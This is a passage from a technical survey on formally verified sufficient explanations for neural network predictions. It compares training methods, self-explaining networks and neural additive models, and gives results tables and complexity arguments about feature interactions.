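| | CC-IBP, 1/255 | 85.6% | 97.0% | 200 |
| | FSCT, 4/255 | 87.6% | 99.7% | 171 |
| TinyImageNet, 4/255 | ordinary | 54.8% | 99.0% | 23 |
| | CC-IBP, 0.25/255 | 46.2% | 97.6% | 558 |
| | CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 44.8% | 94.7% | 804 |
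| | FSCT, 2/255 | 48.6% | 99.6% | 506 |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | ordinary | 54.8% | 88.7% | 6 |
| | CC-IBP, 0.5/255 | 44.8% | 99.7% | 306 |
| | CC-IBP, 1/255 | 42.4% | 98.8% | 465 |
| | FSCT, 4/255 | 44.5% | 99.8% | 684 |

FSCT's clearest success is on TinyImageNet at 8/255, where CROWN freed more than twice as many pixels on the FSCT network as on the CC-IBP network of similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, FSCT freed fewer pixels than CC-IBP but made almost every image explainable. The averages include images on which the attack failed, so some of CC-IBP's lead on CIFAR-10 may come from predictions whose true explanation is empty.

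The explanations are still very large, since freeing 684 of 4,096 pixels leaves 83% of the image in the explanation. FSCT also lowers accuracy compared with ordinary training, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 10 on TinyImageNet. Durand calls the results preliminary and says the greatest remaining challenge is finding counterexamples for individual pixels.

### Networks that output their own explanation

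Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, train a network to produce the explanation together with the prediction. A second output gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features at 0.5 or above form the explanation. During training, the network runs once on the original input and once on a copy in which the features outside the explanation have changed. The loss has three terms:

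prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss

The faithfulness loss is high when the changed copy gets a different prediction. The size loss is the sum of the second output's values, and without it the network could select every feature. The changes can be a fixed replacement, random values or a PGD attack within ε.

With PGD at ε = 0.12, the results were as follows. The Anchors figures are for networks with ordinary training.

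| Images | Accuracy change, points | Size | Attack fails | Anchors: size | Anchors: attack fails | Anchors: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | +0.15 | 1.4% | 99.3% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.96 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 20.9% | 86.5% | 0.8 s |
| ImageNet | −4.7 | 0.5% | 80.9% | 20.3% | 88.9% | 119 s |

The self-explaining networks took well under a millisecond per explanation, but training takes at least twice as much computation as usual.

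These explanations have not been proven sufficient. The middle column gives only the share of images on which PGD failed to change the prediction. On ImageNet, PGD changed the prediction for 19% of the explanations, so those sets are not sufficient.

A very small set may also be less informative than it seems. On digits, 1.4% is about 11 pixels, so the attack during training could change almost the whole image. This is close to ordinary adversarial training, which might make the prediction robust even when every pixel is free to change. In that case, any set of 11 pixels would pass the test, as would an empty set. Durand's check, an attack on all the pixels, could help to show whether this has happened.

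A verifier could try to prove each set sufficient with a single robustness query. However, networks trained against attacks are often very hard to verify, as De Palma's teacher network is. Using propagated bounds in the faithfulness loss might help. Durand suggests a related step, which is to learn which features FSCT should let vary.

### Why additive models are easier to explain

Finding a minimum explanation means asking whether a small set of features exists that, when fixed, guarantees the prediction for every allowed value of the others. Problems with this "exists, then for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks with continuous inputs. With n features, even approximating the smallest size to within a factor slightly below √n is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

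A neural additive model (NAM) avoids this difficulty by giving each feature its own small network and adding up the outputs:

score(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the sign of the score decides the prediction. Suppose it is positive, and let dᵢ be the most that feature i can lower its own term by varying within ε. The terms share no features, so all the worst cases can happen at once. If the features in a set A vary, the lowest score is exactly

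score(x) − Σ dᵢ, summed over the features i in A

*FAME*'s batch certificate has the same form but can reject a safe batch, whereas this formula is exact. Freeing features in increasing order of dᵢ, and stopping before the score would become negative, therefore gives a minimum explanation.

The running example becomes a NAM if training reduces the weight w to 0, because h1 and h2 then both equal ReLU(x1). The margin is then 3.5 − 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x3 + 1), which is 2.5 at the origin. Freeing x1, x2 or x3 alone lowers it by at most 2, 0 or 1, respectively. Freeing x2 and x3 together lowers it by at most 1, so it stays positive, but freeing x1 as well can lower it by 3 and make it negative. The set {x1} is therefore a minimum explanation.

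Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm with two stages:

1. For each feature in parallel, use a verifier to find an interval that contains dᵢ. Keep halving the intervals until they no longer overlap, then sort the features.
2. Use binary search to find how many features, starting with the smallest dᵢ, can vary together.

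The second stage needs about log₂ n queries on the whole model, or about five for 30 features. The first stage needs more, but each query involves a small network with one input. Separating two features with almost equal dᵢ can take many halvings, but the number is at most proportional to the model's size in bits. The printed pseudocode for the binary search returns the features to free, so an implementation should return the others.

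The table compares this with the deletion algorithm, which tests the least sensitive features first.

| Data set | Features, minimum | Time, minimum | Features, deletion | Time, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

Users often interpret a NAM by plotting each fᵢ from sample points, which can miss a narrow dip. When the algorithm used 1,000 evenly spaced samples instead of each verifier query, it took 5 to 7 seconds, but only 31% of its explanations on Credit and 25% on HELOC were provably sufficient.

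### How interactions bring the hardness back

A NAM cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study additive models whose components may each use several features in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* A model's order is the largest number of features that any component uses. They state that finding a minimum explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for some fixed order.

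Their printed proof has a gap because it requires one short term of a logical formula to contain every variable, which limits the formula to a constant number of variables. A different construction proves the result for order 3. It starts from the known Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem of deciding whether some setting of the true/false variables u makes a formula true for every setting of the true/false variables v. The formula is true if at least one of its terms holds, and each term combines up to three conditions on these variables.

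- Each v becomes a feature with the value 0 or 1. Each u becomes two such features, p and q, both 0 at the example.
- Fixing p stands for "u is true", and fixing q stands for "u is false".
- One component per term adds 1 if the term holds, with p = 0 in place of "u" and q = 0 in place of "not u".
- One component per pair subtracts a large number if p and q are both 1.
- The constant is −½, so the score is positive only if some term holds and no pair is (1, 1).

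A sufficient explanation must fix at least one feature in each pair. If it may contain only as many features as there are u variables, it fixes exactly one per pair and no v. It is then sufficient exactly when the corresponding setting of u works for every v. (If the example itself scores below zero, the formula has no solution.)

### Two ways around the hardness

Refaeli and colleagues replace sufficiency with a stricter condition, strong sufficiency, under which a shared feature can take a different worst-case value in each component. The components' largest drops then add up, as in a NAM. For each component and each subset of its features, a verifier bounds the largest drop, and a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest explanation whose total drop stays within the score. Every strongly sufficient set is sufficient, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

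If h1 and h2 were separate components in the running example, strong sufficiency would let x2 be 1 in one and −1 in the other. This error, which IBP also makes, would rule out {x3}. The second approach removes the error by merging components that share features. In the example, x1 and x2 then form one component and x3 forms another. The largest drop is 2 with x1 free, 1 with x2 free, 2 with both free, and 1 with x3 free. The margin is 2.5, so x1 and x2 can vary together, as can x2 and x3, but not all three. The minimum explanations are therefore {x3} and {x1}, as before.

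Merging gives true minimum explanations, but the number of subsets doubles with every feature added to a component. If a model has a component for every pair of features, all the components merge into one. The method therefore suits sparse models, in which only small groups of features interact.

The table compares three kinds of model at ε = 0.1. The explanations for the models with all pairs are minimum only under strong sufficiency.

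| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Features in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (8 features) | no interactions | 86.2% | 1.22 | 6 s |
| | sparse pairs | 87.8% | 1.26 | 50 s |
| | all pairs | 88.9% | 1.57 | 72 s |
| COMPAS, reoffending (13 features) | no interactions | 66.5% | 3.69 | 4 s |
| | sparse pairs | 68.0% | 2.56 | 40 s |
| | all pairs | 67.4% | 6.58 | 26 s |
| Heart disease (13 features) | no interactions | 85.3% | 2.85 | 1 s |
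| | sparse pairs | 85.3% | 2.46 | 183 s |
| | all pairs | 85.3% | 3.79 | 131 s |

On sparse models, the method found smaller explanations than two versions of the deletion algorithm on all nine data sets. For HELOC, its explanations contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two versions. Under strong sufficiency, its explanations were smaller than both versions' on only four of the nine data sets.

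For one heart patient, the explanation found using strong sufficiency had five features, while the one found by the deletion algorithm had eight. Refaeli and colleagues add that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their result rules out only strongly sufficient explanations of that size.

### What the user gives up

The main drawback is a restricted choice of model. Leaving out interactions lowered accuracy by up to 2.7 points in the table, and the loss could be larger where the answer depends mostly on combinations of features. Images are an example, because whether two neighbouring pixels match depends on both. These experiments used only tabular datasets with at most 30 features.

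Allowing larger interactions soon makes the calculation impractical. On bike rental data, accuracy rose from 91.6% at order 2 to 93.0% at order 4. The average time was about four minutes at order 2 and 15 minutes at order 3. At order 4, a usable explanation was found within the one-hour limit for only 32% of the examples.

The small explanations also depend on a small radius. Refaeli and colleagues rescale continuous features, so ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. When they let these features take any value in the range of the training data, the heart disease explanations grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

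A user who already has an ordinary network can detect its main interactions and train a sparse additive model that includes only those interactions. On the heart disease data, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.6%, a difference of two of the 61 test patients, and each explanation took about a minute. The proofs cover the additive model's decisions, so the user has to deploy that model instead of the original network for the proofs to apply.
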